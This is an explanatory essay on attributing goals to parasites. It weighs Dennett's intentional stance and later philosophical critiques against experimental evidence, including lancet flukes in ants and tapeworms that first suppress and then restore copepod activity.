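# Describing parasites as if they had goals, and how well such descriptions predict

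## What it means to say that a parasite wants something

The lancet fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, is a small parasitic flatworm that lives as an adult in the bile ducts of sheep, cattle and other grazing mammals. To get there, its larvae must first pass through a land snail and then an ant. An infected ant will leave its nest, climb a blade of grass, bite into the top and hang on, and a grazing sheep may then swallow it with the grass. The ant does not benefit from this. People who explain the behaviour briefly tend to say that the fluke wants to get into a sheep.

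Saying that a fluke larva wants to get into a sheep lets biologists make predictions, though nobody who says it believes that the larva has any notion of sheep. If the larva wants to get into a sheep, the ant it infects should turn up where sheep feed, but only once the larva can live in one. Biologists reason this way about many parasites, including hairworms whose cricket hosts plunge into water and fungi whose ant hosts die in places that help spores spread. They disagree about how much such descriptions are worth. Experiments can test whether the predictions are right.

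### The life cycle of the lancet fluke

Eggs from the adult flukes leave the mammal in its dung, and snails swallow them while feeding. According to a veterinary review, *Chronic Wasting Due to Liver and Rumen Flukes in Sheep*, larvae hatch in the snail's gut, burrow through its wall and multiply in the digestive gland for about three to four months. A new generation of larvae then moves to the snail's airway, becomes coated in slime, and leaves with the snail's breathing movements. *General overview of the current status of human foodborne trematodiasis* reports that ants of the genus *Formica* eat the resulting slime balls, which hold thousands of larvae.

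*Parasitic Behaviors of the Lancet Liver Fluke* (Kuziel, 2010), a student's course page from Reed College, describes how the larvae separate inside the ant. Close to a third leave the abdomen and move toward the head. The first to reach the subesophageal ganglion, a knot of nerve tissue below the gullet, forms a cyst there and becomes what parasitologists call the brainworm. The other migrating larvae turn back within two days and form cysts in the abdomen, but they do not turn back if an experimenter keeps every larva from settling in the ganglion. Only the larvae in the abdomen can mature in a sheep.

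The *next host* is the species a parasite must reach to continue its life cycle. For a fluke in an ant, that is a sheep or another grazing mammal. *Trophic transmission* is passage to the next host when that host eats the present one. Nearly all flukes travel this way at some point, as do tapeworms and many roundworms. *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines* gives the full list, and uses the common term "definitive host" for the animal in which the parasite becomes an adult and reproduces. The *infective stage* is the stage of development from which a parasite can survive in its next host. If a sheep swallows the ant before the larvae reach this stage, they die. Some studies call a parasite at the infective stage "mature", which can mislead, since it is still a larva.

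### Three ways to predict an infected ant

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what people do when they predict a thing's behavior from its supposed wants. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that the opponent of a chess-playing computer might use to predict its moves. The same stances apply equally well to the ant.

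An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a particular object will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. For the ant, this would mean starting with the cyst in the ganglion, tracing its effects through the nerves to the jaw muscles, and calculating when the jaws will close. Nobody can do this, and *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, a 2018 study that imaged the brainworm in place, describes the mechanisms behind such changes in hosts as almost completely unknown.

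An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of, asks what each part is for, and assumes that every part will do its job. Dennett's example is the typewriter bell that rings as the carriage nears the margin. A parasitologist takes this stance towards the ant when treating the brainworm as the part that fixes the ant to the plant and the abdominal cysts as the part that goes on to infect the sheep. The stance also includes working rules, such as the rule that ants clamp onto plants when it is cool. A field study, *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, supplies the evidence for that rule. Such predictions hold only while every part works, and predicting a breakdown requires going back to the physics.

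Taking the *intentional stance* means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any. Here the observer treats the fluke as having a goal (getting into a sheep) and some information (sheep eat grass), works out the most reasonable next step, and predicts that step. The statement that assigns the goal is a *goal attribution*. The observer needs a fair idea of the fluke's needs and circumstances, but does not need to know anything about ganglia or temperatures.

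By Dennett's definition, a worm can be an intentional system without really having beliefs and desires, as long as people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them. He regarded the choice of stance as practical. A chess computer's opponent thinks about the machine's goals and its repairman thinks about its circuits, and they do not contradict each other. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett's later book on the subject, the psychologist Johnson-Laird made the condition comparative, saying that people adopt the intentional stance because no other stance would work as well.

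That is a harder standard, and the fluke does not obviously meet it. On any particular evening, the temperature is probably a better guide to an infected ant's behavior than what the fluke wants. The goal attribution has to prove useful where nobody has yet found the rule behind the behavior, by leading an observer to a prediction that turns out to be correct.

Dennett also argued that the stance should work for living things in general. Suppose that explorers land on a planet whose inhabitants resemble nothing on Earth. If natural selection has been at work there, the creatures will respond to the more common events around them in ways that normally help them to survive and propagate. The explorers can therefore work out what the creatures need, ascribe the matching desires, ascribe the beliefs that would make sense of their movements, and begin to predict what they will do. Dennett called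 this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". He admitted that it is circular, since the ascribed beliefs and desires depend on each other, but they are also constrained by the creatures' demonstrable needs, the regularities of their behaviour, and the assumption that selection has designed them well.

That argument depends on the words "common" and "normally", so it doesn't justify predictions about situations that are rare or that selection has never acted on. Dennett himself called intentional predictions precarious. An observer may attribute the wrong goal or the wrong information to a system, or a goal that doesn't single out one best move. A system whose design is less than optimal will also eventually do something that nobody could have predicted by asking what was reasonable.

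Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher largely on Dennett's side, thought this approach too permissive. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he argued that talk of wants is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signals, meets this test because "getting food" is the only description that covers all the episodes. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical already explains everything it does, so the behaviour doesn't justify talk of wants.

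Bennett did not discuss parasites, but his test gives little support for goal talk about the lancet fluke, because one kind of signal sets off one kind of movement, much as with the tentacles. Other parasites affect their hosts in different ways. One roundworm leaves its ant looking like a berry, in plain view of birds, while a hairworm's cricket jumps into a pond and the fluke's ant bites a grass blade. These cases share no stimulus or movement, but each brings a parasite to the place where its life cycle continues, and describing that similarity takes something like the notion of a goal. So by Bennett's standard, goal talk may suit parasites as a class better than it suits any single species.

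### Reasons that nobody has represented

Dennett used the lancet fluke as an example for two decades, usually while discussing something else. He was interested in whether ideas can spread, as parasites do, without benefiting the people who carry them. In *Memes* (Dennett, 1998), he argues that when an infected ant climbs a stalk, the fluke benefits, so asking how the climb helps the ant is the wrong question. His 1971 paper had held that we cannot suppose creatures normally desire their own destruction. An infected ant seems to be an exception only if the observer attributes the goal of the climb to the ant rather than the fluke.

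Dennett opened his book on religion, *Breaking the Spell* (2006), with the same comparison. Campbell, reviewing the book, summarised that opening by saying that the fluke "wants to get into a sheep or goat", without scare quotes around the verb or any qualification. Dennett put the point most compactly in *Comment on Boudry* (2018), where he called the fluke "clueless" and the reason for its effect on the ant "unmistakable".

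Dennett calls a reason of this sort a *free-floating rationale*. The reason the infected ant hangs on the grass is that sheep eat grass and the larvae need a sheep. This helps explain why the behaviour exists, but neither the ant nor the fluke ever had the reason in mind, and nobody did until parasitologists worked it out. In his 2002 talk *Dangerous memes*, he said of parasites that sterilise their hosts that they "don't have to have minds to have a plan". The human taste for sugar is a more familiar example. People eat sweet things because they like them, and the liking exists because it helped their ancestors survive, but nobody needs to think about survival while eating.

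Now that sugar is cheap, the sweet tooth also shows that a behaviour can diverge from its rationale. Dennett described this gap using a distinction borrowed from David McFarland. The "goal function" is what would be best for an organism's genes. The "cost function" is the simpler standard that actually governs the organism's behaviour, and it follows the goal function when all goes well. A free-floating rationale describes the goal function, so anyone who predicts an ant's behaviour from "the fluke wants a sheep" is assuming that the two functions still agree in that case.

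"Unmistakable" may also be too strong. The rationale is correct only if sheep and cattle swallow infected ants more often than healthy ones. A 2009 post on the invertebrate zoology blog *snail tentacles* noted that data on this would be ideal, but that the lancet fluke is a poor system for collecting them. A blog post is weak evidence of a gap in the literature, but such data are clearly hard to collect, because sheep swallow ants by accident and it is difficult to count what they swallow.

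### How selection produces behaviour that looks chosen

Suppose that lancet flukes inherit differences in how their larvae affect an ant. With most strains the ant behaves normally and sheep seldom swallow it. The larvae of one strain happen to disturb the ant's nervous system so that it lingers on plants. Sheep swallow more of those ants, so that strain sheds more eggs and makes up a larger share of the next generation. Any later variant that keeps the ant higher on the plant, or keeps it there at hours when sheep are more likely to eat it, spreads in the same way. After many generations, the ants behave as though someone had planned their route. *Survival of the feces*, a study of lungworms in cane toads, argues more generally that parasites that can alter their hosts to their own advantage may leave more offspring than others of their species with less specific effects. It adds that such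 traits may evolve quickly because parasites breed fast and in great numbers.

In the model Kuziel presents, *p* is the chance that the larvae reach a sheep if the brainworm does nothing to the ant, and *m* is the chance if it manipulates the ant. The gain from manipulation is *m* − *p*. More effort raises *m* by less and less, while the losses keep rising, partly because an ant at the top of a grass blade is exposed to dangers it would escape in the nest. Selection favours the level of effort at which the gain exceeds the losses by the widest margin. A planner who knew the figures and wanted as many related flukes as possible to reproduce would choose the same level, so an observer can treat the result of selection as if a planner had chosen it.

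The brainworm, the larva that holds the ant on the grass, never reproduces, so "the fluke wants to get into a sheep" is false of it if taken literally. Dennett conceded this in a footnote, where he followed the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson in saying that the larva dies for the benefit of its near-clones elsewhere in the ant. Kuziel reports that when experimenters move every larva from one ant into an ant of its own, each becomes a brainworm, so any of them could have filled the role. Kuziel adds that the larvae in a slime ball may descend from different adults. If they are only distantly related, help to kin no longer explains the sacrifice, and the explanation has to be selection between whole groups of larvae. Either way, the attributed goal belongs to a lineage or a group, and an individual worm may act against what it would "want" for itself.

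Biologists can attribute an ant's behaviour to a parasitic worm such as a fluke by using Richard Dawkins's concept of the *extended phenotype*, which is an effect of an organism's genes outside its own body. A phenotype is ordinarily the set of traits that an organism's genes help to produce in the organism itself. Dawkins argued that selection can act on a gene through any effect that alters how many copies the gene leaves, wherever that effect occurs. Selection can therefore act on a fluke gene that changes how an ant moves, just as it can on one that changes the shape of the fluke's sucker. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, a 2026 analysis that pools many studies of parasitic worms, treats such changes in hosts as a prime example of an extended phenotype.

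*Host manipulation* is a change in a host's behaviour or appearance that selection favoured because it helps the parasite. A *by-product* is a change in an infected host that selection did not favour for any benefit to the parasite, even if it happens to help. Because the definitions depend on evolutionary history, it is often hard to tell the two apart. For example, sickness may slow an animal and make it easier to catch, whether or not selection favoured that effect. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*, a study of small freshwater crustaceans, raises another possibility, that the host may be compensating for the damage in a way that exposes it to predators and so helps the parasite. *Survival of the feces* proposes testing for manipulation by checking whether the parasite gains or loses from the change. A loss is evidence against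 manipulation, but a gain is much weaker evidence for it, because by-products and the host's own compensation can also help the parasite.

Attributing a goal to a parasite helps here only if it leads us to expect things that we would not expect from sickness alone. We can test whether the goal predicts when the host changes, and in particular whether the change begins only once the parasite is infective. We can also test whether it predicts the result, such as the host ending up in the right predator or the right place, and what else changes in the host, including changes that do not benefit the parasite.

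## How an attributed goal becomes a testable prediction

The intentional stance is quick to apply to people because we already know roughly what they want and what they can see. To apply it to a parasite, researchers have to find out which goals to attribute to it and what it can sense.

Dennett's 1987 recipe for using the intentional stance, which Veit (2021) quotes in full in *Agential thinking*, needs more steps to produce a testable prediction. The observer has to name the unit that has the goal, state the goal, list what that unit can detect and alter, account for the drawbacks of each action and any constraints, derive the best action, and compare it with what hosts do. The lancet fluke is a simple enough case to go through every step, and the word "wants" contributes rather little to the prediction.

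### Working out what a lancet fluke should do

The goal could belong to the brainworm or to the whole group of larvae inside an ant. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019) explains that an observer must choose, because a trait has an optimum only relative to some agent with some goal, and what is best for an individual may not be best for its group. The same trait is best for both when the members of the group are clones. If the larvae in an ant are near-clones, it makes no difference whether we attribute the goal to the brainworm or to the group.

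Kuziel says the larvae may descend from several adults. If they do, the prediction depends on whether the goal is attributed to single larvae or to the group. The brainworm gives up its own chance to reproduce, so each larva would do best if an unrelated larva took that role. An observer who attributes the goal to single larvae should therefore expect them to avoid the ganglion, while one who attributes it to the group should not. Saying that the larvae "want" something doesn't specify which attribution is right, but measuring how closely they are related would help.

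In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) offer a rough test of whether something is a candidate for having a goal: whether it could maintain itself and reproduce after being removed and put back at random in its normal surroundings. A free-living cell passes, but a heart fails because it works only if a surgeon connects it to the right vessels. A lone brainworm would also fail, since it never reproduces, while a group of larvae moved to another ant would have a better chance of passing.

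The goal needs careful wording because different wordings can lead to different predictions. Bourrat and Barron note that we can equally well say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on how far ahead we look. Similarly, "the fluke wants to be swallowed by a sheep" implies that the ant should climb as soon as the larvae can make it climb, whereas "the fluke wants to reproduce in a sheep" implies that the ant should stay safe until the larvae reach the infective stage. People who say that the fluke wants to get into a sheep presumably mean the second, but their words fit the first just as well.

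The observer must also get the goal from somewhere other than the behaviour under test, because, as Okasha (2022) writes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the goal is "heavily underdetermined by the process's actual behaviour". An ant on a grass blade might equally be keeping cool or avoiding its nestmates. With parasites, the observer can get the goal from the life cycle. Adult flukes lay their eggs in the bile ducts of grazing mammals, which a parasitologist can establish without looking at an ant.

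The next step is to specify what the larvae can detect and alter, which we cannot work out from what they "want". Dennett's recipe would have us credit the fluke with the beliefs it ought to have, such as that sheep are grazing nearby, but a larva in a cyst inside an ant cannot detect a sheep. At best it can respond to something that usually accompanies sheep. Okasha discusses a similar case in freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. Their main cue is light, although the benefit is probably something that varies with light, such as escape from predators. An experimenter with a lamp could therefore move the plankton without benefiting them. The brainworm can somehow make the ant's jaws close, but nobody could have deduced from the goal that it would act on the jaws.

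The costs come from the ant's ecology, since a spider or a hot afternoon may kill an ant on a grass blade and its larvae with it. A small calculation shows how the costs enter. Suppose that in a given hour an ant on the grass has a chance *s* of being swallowed by a sheep and a chance *d* of dying uselessly, and that an ant in the nest faces neither. Let *V* be the number of offspring that the larvae can expect once a sheep swallows them, and *W* the number they can expect if the ant survives the hour. Staying in the nest is worth *W*. Climbing is worth *sV* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*W*. Climbing is therefore the better choice when

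*s*(*V* − *W*) > *dW*.

Before the larvae are infective, *V* is zero and the condition cannot hold, so the ant should stay in the nest. Once they are infective, *V* is larger than *W*, because an ant that survives may still die before a sheep eats it. The ant should then climb in the hours when sheep are likely to eat it and little else is likely to kill it. Predicting an actual time of day requires grazing records to estimate *s*, records of ant deaths to estimate *d*, and infection experiments to estimate *V*. The word "wants" added only the assumption that the parasite takes whichever option leaves it more offspring.

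Infected ants climb in the evening and clamp on when it is cool, which fits the calculation if heat is a large part of *d*. This is weak support, because biologists knew what the ants did long before anyone wrote down such a condition, and an observer who already knows the answer can usually find values of *s* and *d* that produce it. A prediction about a host nobody has watched, or a stage of infection nobody has examined, would be a much stronger test.

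### What each gene would wish for

The calculation covered only the fluke's interests, but the ant has interests too. Dawkins (1990), in *Parasites, desiderata lists and the paradox of the organism*, proposed a way to compare them. A desiderata list sets out what a gene would want the body it is in to do, if genes could want things. The method covers every gene in the body, including those of any parasites. How far a parasite's list differs from its host's depends on how the parasite's genes get from the present body to the next.

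Most of an animal's own genes are passed on by the same route, in its eggs or sperm, so their attributed goals are the same: the animal should stay alive, find food and breed. A parasite passed on inside the host's eggs would have much the same goals. The lancet fluke leaves its ant host when a sheep eats the ant, so its goals would have little to do with the welfare of the ant's colony.

Until the fluke's larvae are infective, the goals attributed to the fluke and the ant both require the ant to avoid being eaten. After that, only the ant's goal does. An infected ant should therefore avoid being eaten early in the infection and become more likely to be eaten later. Attributed goals also predict differences between species. Parasites that travel in the host's eggs should generally leave its survival and breeding alone, while parasites that need a predator to eat the host should make it less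 likely to survive.

The same reasoning applies to genes in the host's own genome that have an unusual route into the next generation. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that stops males from making any sperm with a Y chromosome. The males produce far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly. But a male passes on the genes on his X chromosome only in sperm that carry an X, so the loss doesn't harm those genes and removes their competitors. As with the fluke, anyone who knows how the genes are passed on can make a fair guess at the conflict before seeing it.

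### The dispute over agential thinking

Philosophers call this *agential thinking*, which Veit defines as modelling something as though it made choices to reach a goal. The debate is mostly about whether talking this way helps biologists learn more.

Okasha accepts attributing goals to an organism only if its traits evolved to serve one overall end, its fitness, a condition Okasha calls *unity of purpose*. The condition is needed because a goal, unlike a function, belongs to the whole organism rather than to a single trait. Okasha's example of an organism without this unity is an ant infected by the lancet fluke, whose foraging serves the ant but whose nightly climb does not. A biologist who treats the ant as a fully unified agent will not understand what it is doing. Attributing the climb to the fluke, as Dennett did, solves the problem, provided that the fluke larvae have common interests.

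That proviso could be tested. If Okasha is right, goal attributions should work well when the parasites in a host are close relatives, and badly when they are unrelated or belong to two species that need different next hosts.

Okasha set out the condition in the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. In a review of the book, Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, since people have conflicting aims and we still treat them as agents. Wilson adds that we can always restore unity by enriching the description. For example, some plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile. Okasha would attribute the goal to those genes, but we could instead say that the plant has decided to put up with them.

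Somebody might predict from what the fluke needs that the ant will climb a grass blade. We could say that the ant has a goal too, and has decided to tolerate the fluke, but nobody would predict the climb from that. Wilson is right that we can't use unity of purpose to determine exactly when to stop treating something as an agent, but we can still choose between agents by comparing how well the predictions succeed.

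Gardner, an evolutionary biologist reviewing the same book, thinks that only prediction matters. In Gardner's view, Okasha spends too long asking whether organisms resemble agents, and should ask instead whether thinking of them as agents helps biologists form testable hypotheses. All models are false in some respect, and biologists who study rabbit populations work with fractions of a rabbit. Biologists can also calculate an optimum without believing that the animal has reached it. Gardner argues that thinking about agents is useful because people are unusually good at problems about agents and goals, and can quickly solve a problem in that form that they would fail to solve as abstract logic.

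Gardner's case would be strongest if biologists could point to discoveries they made by asking what an organism wanted and would otherwise have missed. The popularity of goal talk is not enough, since biologists might use it often simply because it is hard to resist, as Okasha replied to Gardner, according to Veit.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes that worry furthest. He warned of "Darwinian paranoia" in a 2009 book that Veit quotes at length. The phrase is Richard Francis's, for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution. Once we have explained one thing by an agenda, we become reluctant to accept any explanation without one. Dennett replied that he had expected many embarrassing examples and found none in the book.

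Veit's best example comes from experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Other mutants then arise that use the oxygen without making glue, and they multiply until the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants "cheats" and treated them as a problem that any group of cells had to solve. Rainey and Kerr suggested in 2010 that cheats might be useful to the mat because they can leave it and found new ones, much as seeds do. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups whose life cycle made use of cheats became fitter than groups from which cheats were removed.

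Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this idea hard to see. That is plausible, but Veit infers it mainly from how obvious the idea looks in hindsight, and cites nobody who rejected the idea because of the word. Veit also acknowledges that the biologists' mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking about agents at all. An observer who had asked what the mat needed to reproduce might have reached Rainey and Kerr's idea sooner.

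Bourrat and Barron give a similar case in honeybees. Biologists once assumed that the workers' role was to serve the queen, which hid the extent to which the workers collectively control her. In both cases, goal talk misled people who had attributed the goal to the wrong unit or described it wrongly. For parasites, the strongest evidence for Godfrey-Smith's view would be a record of symptoms that researchers called manipulation because the symptoms suited the parasite, but that later proved to be by-products.

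*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) argues that the idea of agency has added nothing to experimental biology. DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticise biologists and philosophers who hold that all organisms can pursue goals and that neither mechanism nor natural selection explains this capacity. They reply that if an organism's goals are just the outcomes that selection has favoured, "agency" is a new name for adaptation. If the goals are something more, they argue, they must be psychological, and very few organisms have the brains for psychological goals. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept and that applying it throughout biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

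They also set a fair test, which is that anyone who thinks agency has explanatory value of its own should find cases where it leads to different predictions from natural selection. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing does not help a doctor predict when healing will fail. Philip Ball, in *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, answers that agency can be a real property of organisms and still arise from ordinary mechanisms, just as freezing is real but arises from molecules. On that view, agency was never meant to compete with adaptation, so the critique rests on a category error.

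Goal talk about parasites does not depend on who wins this argument. The fluke's goal comes from its life cycle and from what selection would favour, so it is very unlikely to lead to a prediction that contradicts selection. DiFrisco and Gawne would call it a repackaged adaptive explanation, and they would probably be right, since the condition for climbing contains chances and numbers of offspring but no wants. That leaves Bourrat and Barron's more modest claim that goal explanations are short and suggest hypotheses but risk leaving out details that matter. Saying that the fluke wants to reproduce in a sheep leads quickly to the condition, but a biologist who stops at that description will know nothing about *s*, *d* or *V*.

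### Telling an adaptation from a symptom

By the 1990s, parasitologists had described many changes in infected animals and had called many of them adaptive simply because a parasite might benefit. In 1995, Robert Poulin published a critical review that proposed stricter criteria. A change is more likely to be an adaptation if it is complex, if it shows signs of purposive design (it fits its supposed function too well to be an accident), if similar changes have evolved independently in several lineages, and if it has been shown to raise the fitness of the parasite, or of the host if the adaptation is the host's.

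The lancet fluke does well on the first two criteria, complexity and apparent fit to a purpose. An infected ant leaves the nest, climbs a plant, bites it and holds on, which is much more complex than moving slowly and puts the ant on the part that sheep eat. Some fungi also cause ants to die attached to plants, which counts towards the criterion of independent evolution, although a fungus benefits from the position in a different way. The last criterion, increased transmission, is the hardest to meet. Without figures on which ants sheep swallow, it remains unproven that the behaviour helps the fluke reach sheep, even though this is the best-known example of manipulation in the philosophical literature.

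Two of the criteria depend partly on the observer. Whether a change looks designed depends on what the observer thinks it is for, so someone who has already attributed a goal to the parasite will see design more readily. How complex a change appears depends partly on how closely anyone has studied it. Independent evolution and measured fitness are safer guides because they depend less on the observer's expectations, but they are harder to establish.

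### Three checks on a prediction

Poulin's criteria concern why a change evolved. Judging a goal attribution also requires knowing whether anyone learned anything from it, and three checks help determine this.

The prediction should follow from the goal and the life cycle from which the observer inferred it. If the observer also had to know which cue the host responds to, or had already seen the behaviour, the goal deserves less credit for the prediction. "The ant will go where sheep feed" meets this standard, but "the ant will bite a grass blade on a cool evening" does not, because it relies on facts about ants, temperature and grazing.

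A prediction drawn from a parasite's supposed goal has to differ from what illness alone would produce, so comparing infected hosts with healthy ones is not enough. A better comparison is with hosts that carry the same parasite before it is infective, or that have similar damage from another cause. A sick ant might well linger outside its nest, but it would be odd for illness alone to make it climb a plant every evening and lock its jaws.

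Testing the prediction means checking both what the host does and what happens to it afterwards, and one part can be right while the other is wrong. Ants infected with the fluke do go where sheep feed, but that does not show whether the fluke benefits.

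## When the host's behaviour changes

The reasoning about the lancet fluke and its ant applies to any parasite that needs a predator to eat its host. Before the parasite reaches the infective stage, it should make its host harder to catch than an uninfected animal, and afterwards easier to catch. Biologists call a decrease in an infected host's risk of being eaten *predation suppression* and an increase *predation enhancement*.

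Suppression is the more surprising half of this prediction. Hardly anyone would guess, without thinking about what the parasite needs, that an infection protects an animal from predators for a week or two and stops protecting it at about the time the parasite could survive inside the predator. The other half is easier to guess, because anyone might expect predators to catch sick animals more often and the risk to grow as the parasite grows.

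### What a parasite gains at each stage

Suppose predators eat one kind of host at a constant rate of 0.05 a day, or roughly one host in twenty, and the parasite becomes infective on day 11. The chance that the host lives that long is e^(−0.05 × 11), or about 58%. If the parasite halves the rate at which its host is eaten, the chance rises to e^(−0.275), or about 76%. Nearly a third more parasites then reach the infective stage, so selection should favour any strain that can do this without losing much fitness in other ways. The rate is invented, but eleven days is about right for two worms that develop in copepods, tiny freshwater crustaceans.

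Suppression may slow the parasite's growth, because a host that keeps still to avoid predators also finds less of the food the parasite needs to grow. Hafer (2016), in *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens*, names this trade-off as a limit on how far suppression can evolve. In the example, halving the death rate no longer benefits the parasite once its development takes 22 days instead of 11, because 0.025 × 22 equals 0.05 × 11.

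After the parasite becomes infective, survival matters less than which death comes first. Let *q* be the daily rate at which the right predator eats the host, *w* the rate at which dead-end predators do (animals that eat the host but in which the parasite cannot live), and *o* the rate of death from everything else. If the rates are constant, the chance that the right predator gets there first is

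*q* / (*q* + *w* + *o*).

With *q* at 0.05 and the other two at 0.025 each, that chance is 50%. A parasite that doubles *q* alone raises the chance to 67%. One that makes its host careless in general doubles both *q* and *w*, which raises the chance only to 57%. If predators cause every death, doubling both rates means the host dies sooner but is no more likely to be eaten by the right predator.

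Suppression does not have this problem, because reducing any cause of host death helps the parasite before it becomes infective. Selection should therefore produce suppression more readily than enhancement, if the two carry similar fitness penalties. This conclusion depends on the assumption of constant rates, though. If most hosts would otherwise die together at the end of a season, the parasite must be transmitted before then, and even indiscriminate enhancement helps. Hafer reports a similar result from published models, in which enhancement that carries a fitness penalty is most likely to evolve where few parasites would otherwise reach the next host and many die waiting.

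For the timing, biologists usually cite a model that Parker and colleagues published in 2009, in *When should a trophically transmitted parasite manipulate its host?* Citing that model, Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, expect a parasite to switch from suppression to enhancement when it becomes infective. In *Two different strategies of host manipulation allow parasites to persist*, de Vries and van Langevelde suggest from a later model that early suppression may have evolved more often than biologists assume. Their suggestion still rests on modelling, and testing whether real hosts become safer requires experiments in which researchers know the day each host became infected.

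### Worms in copepods

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives in three hosts in turn. Its larva develops in a copepod, moves to a three-spined stickleback when the fish eats the copepod, and reproduces in the gut of a bird that eats the fish. Hammerschmidt and colleagues found in 2009 that a larva that enters a stickleback too early always fails to infect it. They also found that copepods became less active while the larva was developing and more active once it was ready to infect a fish.

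In *When parasites disagree* (2015), Nina Hafer and Manfred Milinski repeated the test as part of a larger experiment. They kept laboratory-bred copepods singly in small wells of water and gave some a tapeworm larva on day 0 and others a larva on day 7. Every other day from day 9 to day 23, a machine dropped the whole plate of wells by three millimetres to imitate a predator that has struck and missed. A copepod should then keep still, because the predator is probably nearby and likely to try again. The researchers filmed the animals for a minute, starting just after the drop, and scored whether each one moved in each two-second interval. They did the scoring without knowing which animals were infected.

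On day 9, copepods infected on day 0 were less active than uninfected ones. Their activity rose between days 9 and 13, as the parasite larvae inside them became infective. Copepods infected on day 7 went through the same changes about a week later. Their activity fell between days 9 and 11, when the larvae were two to four days old, and rose again between days 15 and 19. Uninfected copepods showed no significant change at any point.

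On day 13, copepods with older larvae were significantly more active than copepods with younger ones. Because the infections were staggered, this difference is hard to explain by anything except the parasite's age. All the copepods lived through the same days under the same conditions, so a change in temperature or handling would have affected both groups at once.

But only half of the prediction came true. Hafer and Milinski found that the larvae first suppressed the copepods' activity and then stopped doing so, but never raised it above the normal level. Once the larvae were at least ten days old, infected copepods moved about as much as uninfected ones. They point out that their 2015 experiment measured how active the copepods were, while Hammerschmidt and colleagues had found enhancement mainly in how soon copepods started moving again after the jolt, and much less in their activity.

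The roundworm *Camallanus lacustris* also develops in copepods, and reproduces in perch. Tapeworms and roundworms are only distantly related, so a similar pattern in both would suggest that selection had produced it twice. Hafer and Milinski tested the roundworm in 2016 with the same jolting machine, this time measuring how long each copepod waited before moving as well as how active it was. Infected copepods were less active than uninfected ones from 2 to 10 days after infection, and for much of that time they also waited longer before moving. From around day 11, when the larva becomes infective, they were slightly more active and quicker to move than uninfected ones, but the difference was significant only on some days and much smaller than the earlier suppression.

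A copepod that moves less does not necessarily survive longer. Weinreich, Benesh and Milinski (2012), in *Suppression of predation on the intermediate host by two trophically-transmitted parasites*, tested survival by offering sticklebacks a choice of infected and uninfected copepods. The fish ate fewer of the copepods that carried developing larvae, and the protection was about equally strong for the tapeworm and the roundworm. This is the best evidence for the surprising half of the prediction, that developing larvae protect their host, because it measures directly whether hosts get eaten. Weinreich and colleagues add that suppression, in the studies available to them, was weaker than the enhancement often reported for infective worms. So even if suppression evolves more readily, it need not have the larger effect. The evidence for enhancement in copepods is less consistent. Wedekind and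 Milinski found in 1996 that sticklebacks caught more copepods with infective tapeworms, whereas Urdal and colleagues had reported a year earlier that the tapeworm changed copepods' activity but not their risk of being eaten.

A copepod with a young larva might move less simply because it is ill, and a fish might then overlook it. Hafer and Milinski gave two reasons against this explanation. Copepods with two young larvae should have been under more stress than copepods with one, but were no less active. The stress would also have to end at about the time the larva became infective, even though the larva had grown. These are good reasons, although one larva could already cause the maximum stress response.

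The copepod's return to normal activity needs less explanation. A growing worm takes energy from its host, and a hungry animal takes more risks to feed. Hafer and Milinski therefore suggest that the young tapeworm might actively suppress the copepod's movements and later just stop doing so. In their 2016 paper, they were more doubtful that hunger was the explanation, because earlier work had found no sign that the tapeworm depletes a copepod's reserves.

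Breeding experiments can show whether selection can act on such an effect. Hafer-Hahmann selected *Schistocephalus* for or against manipulating copepods over three generations, and the manipulation changed in response. The tapeworms therefore inherit differences in how they affect their hosts, which must be true if natural selection explains the manipulation but need not be if it is simply a result of sickness.

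Dianne and colleagues described a similar reversal in 2011 for another parasite, an acanthocephalan, which is a worm with a spiny proboscis that lives as a larva in small crustaceans. The title of their paper, *Protection first then facilitation*, states the order expected from the parasite's supposed goal. Malaria parasites may have a comparable effect on mosquitoes. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* describes the mosquitoes as less persistent feeders while the parasite is not yet infective.

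*Parasite-induced aggression and impaired contest ability in a fish host* reports that young rainbow trout became less aggressive soon after infection with an eye fluke, and more aggressive than uninfected trout once the fluke's larvae could infect a bird. The link to the fluke's benefit is less direct here, because it assumes that aggressive trout are easier for birds to catch. The infected trout also lost their fights for territory, which might expose them further to birds but could equally be a symptom of eye disease.

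### The same tapeworm in sticklebacks

After leaving the copepod, *Schistocephalus* has to wait again, growing inside the stickleback for weeks before it can reproduce in a bird. Researchers usually treat it as infective once it weighs 50 milligrams. The attributed goal is the same as before, so the tapeworm should protect the fish until then.

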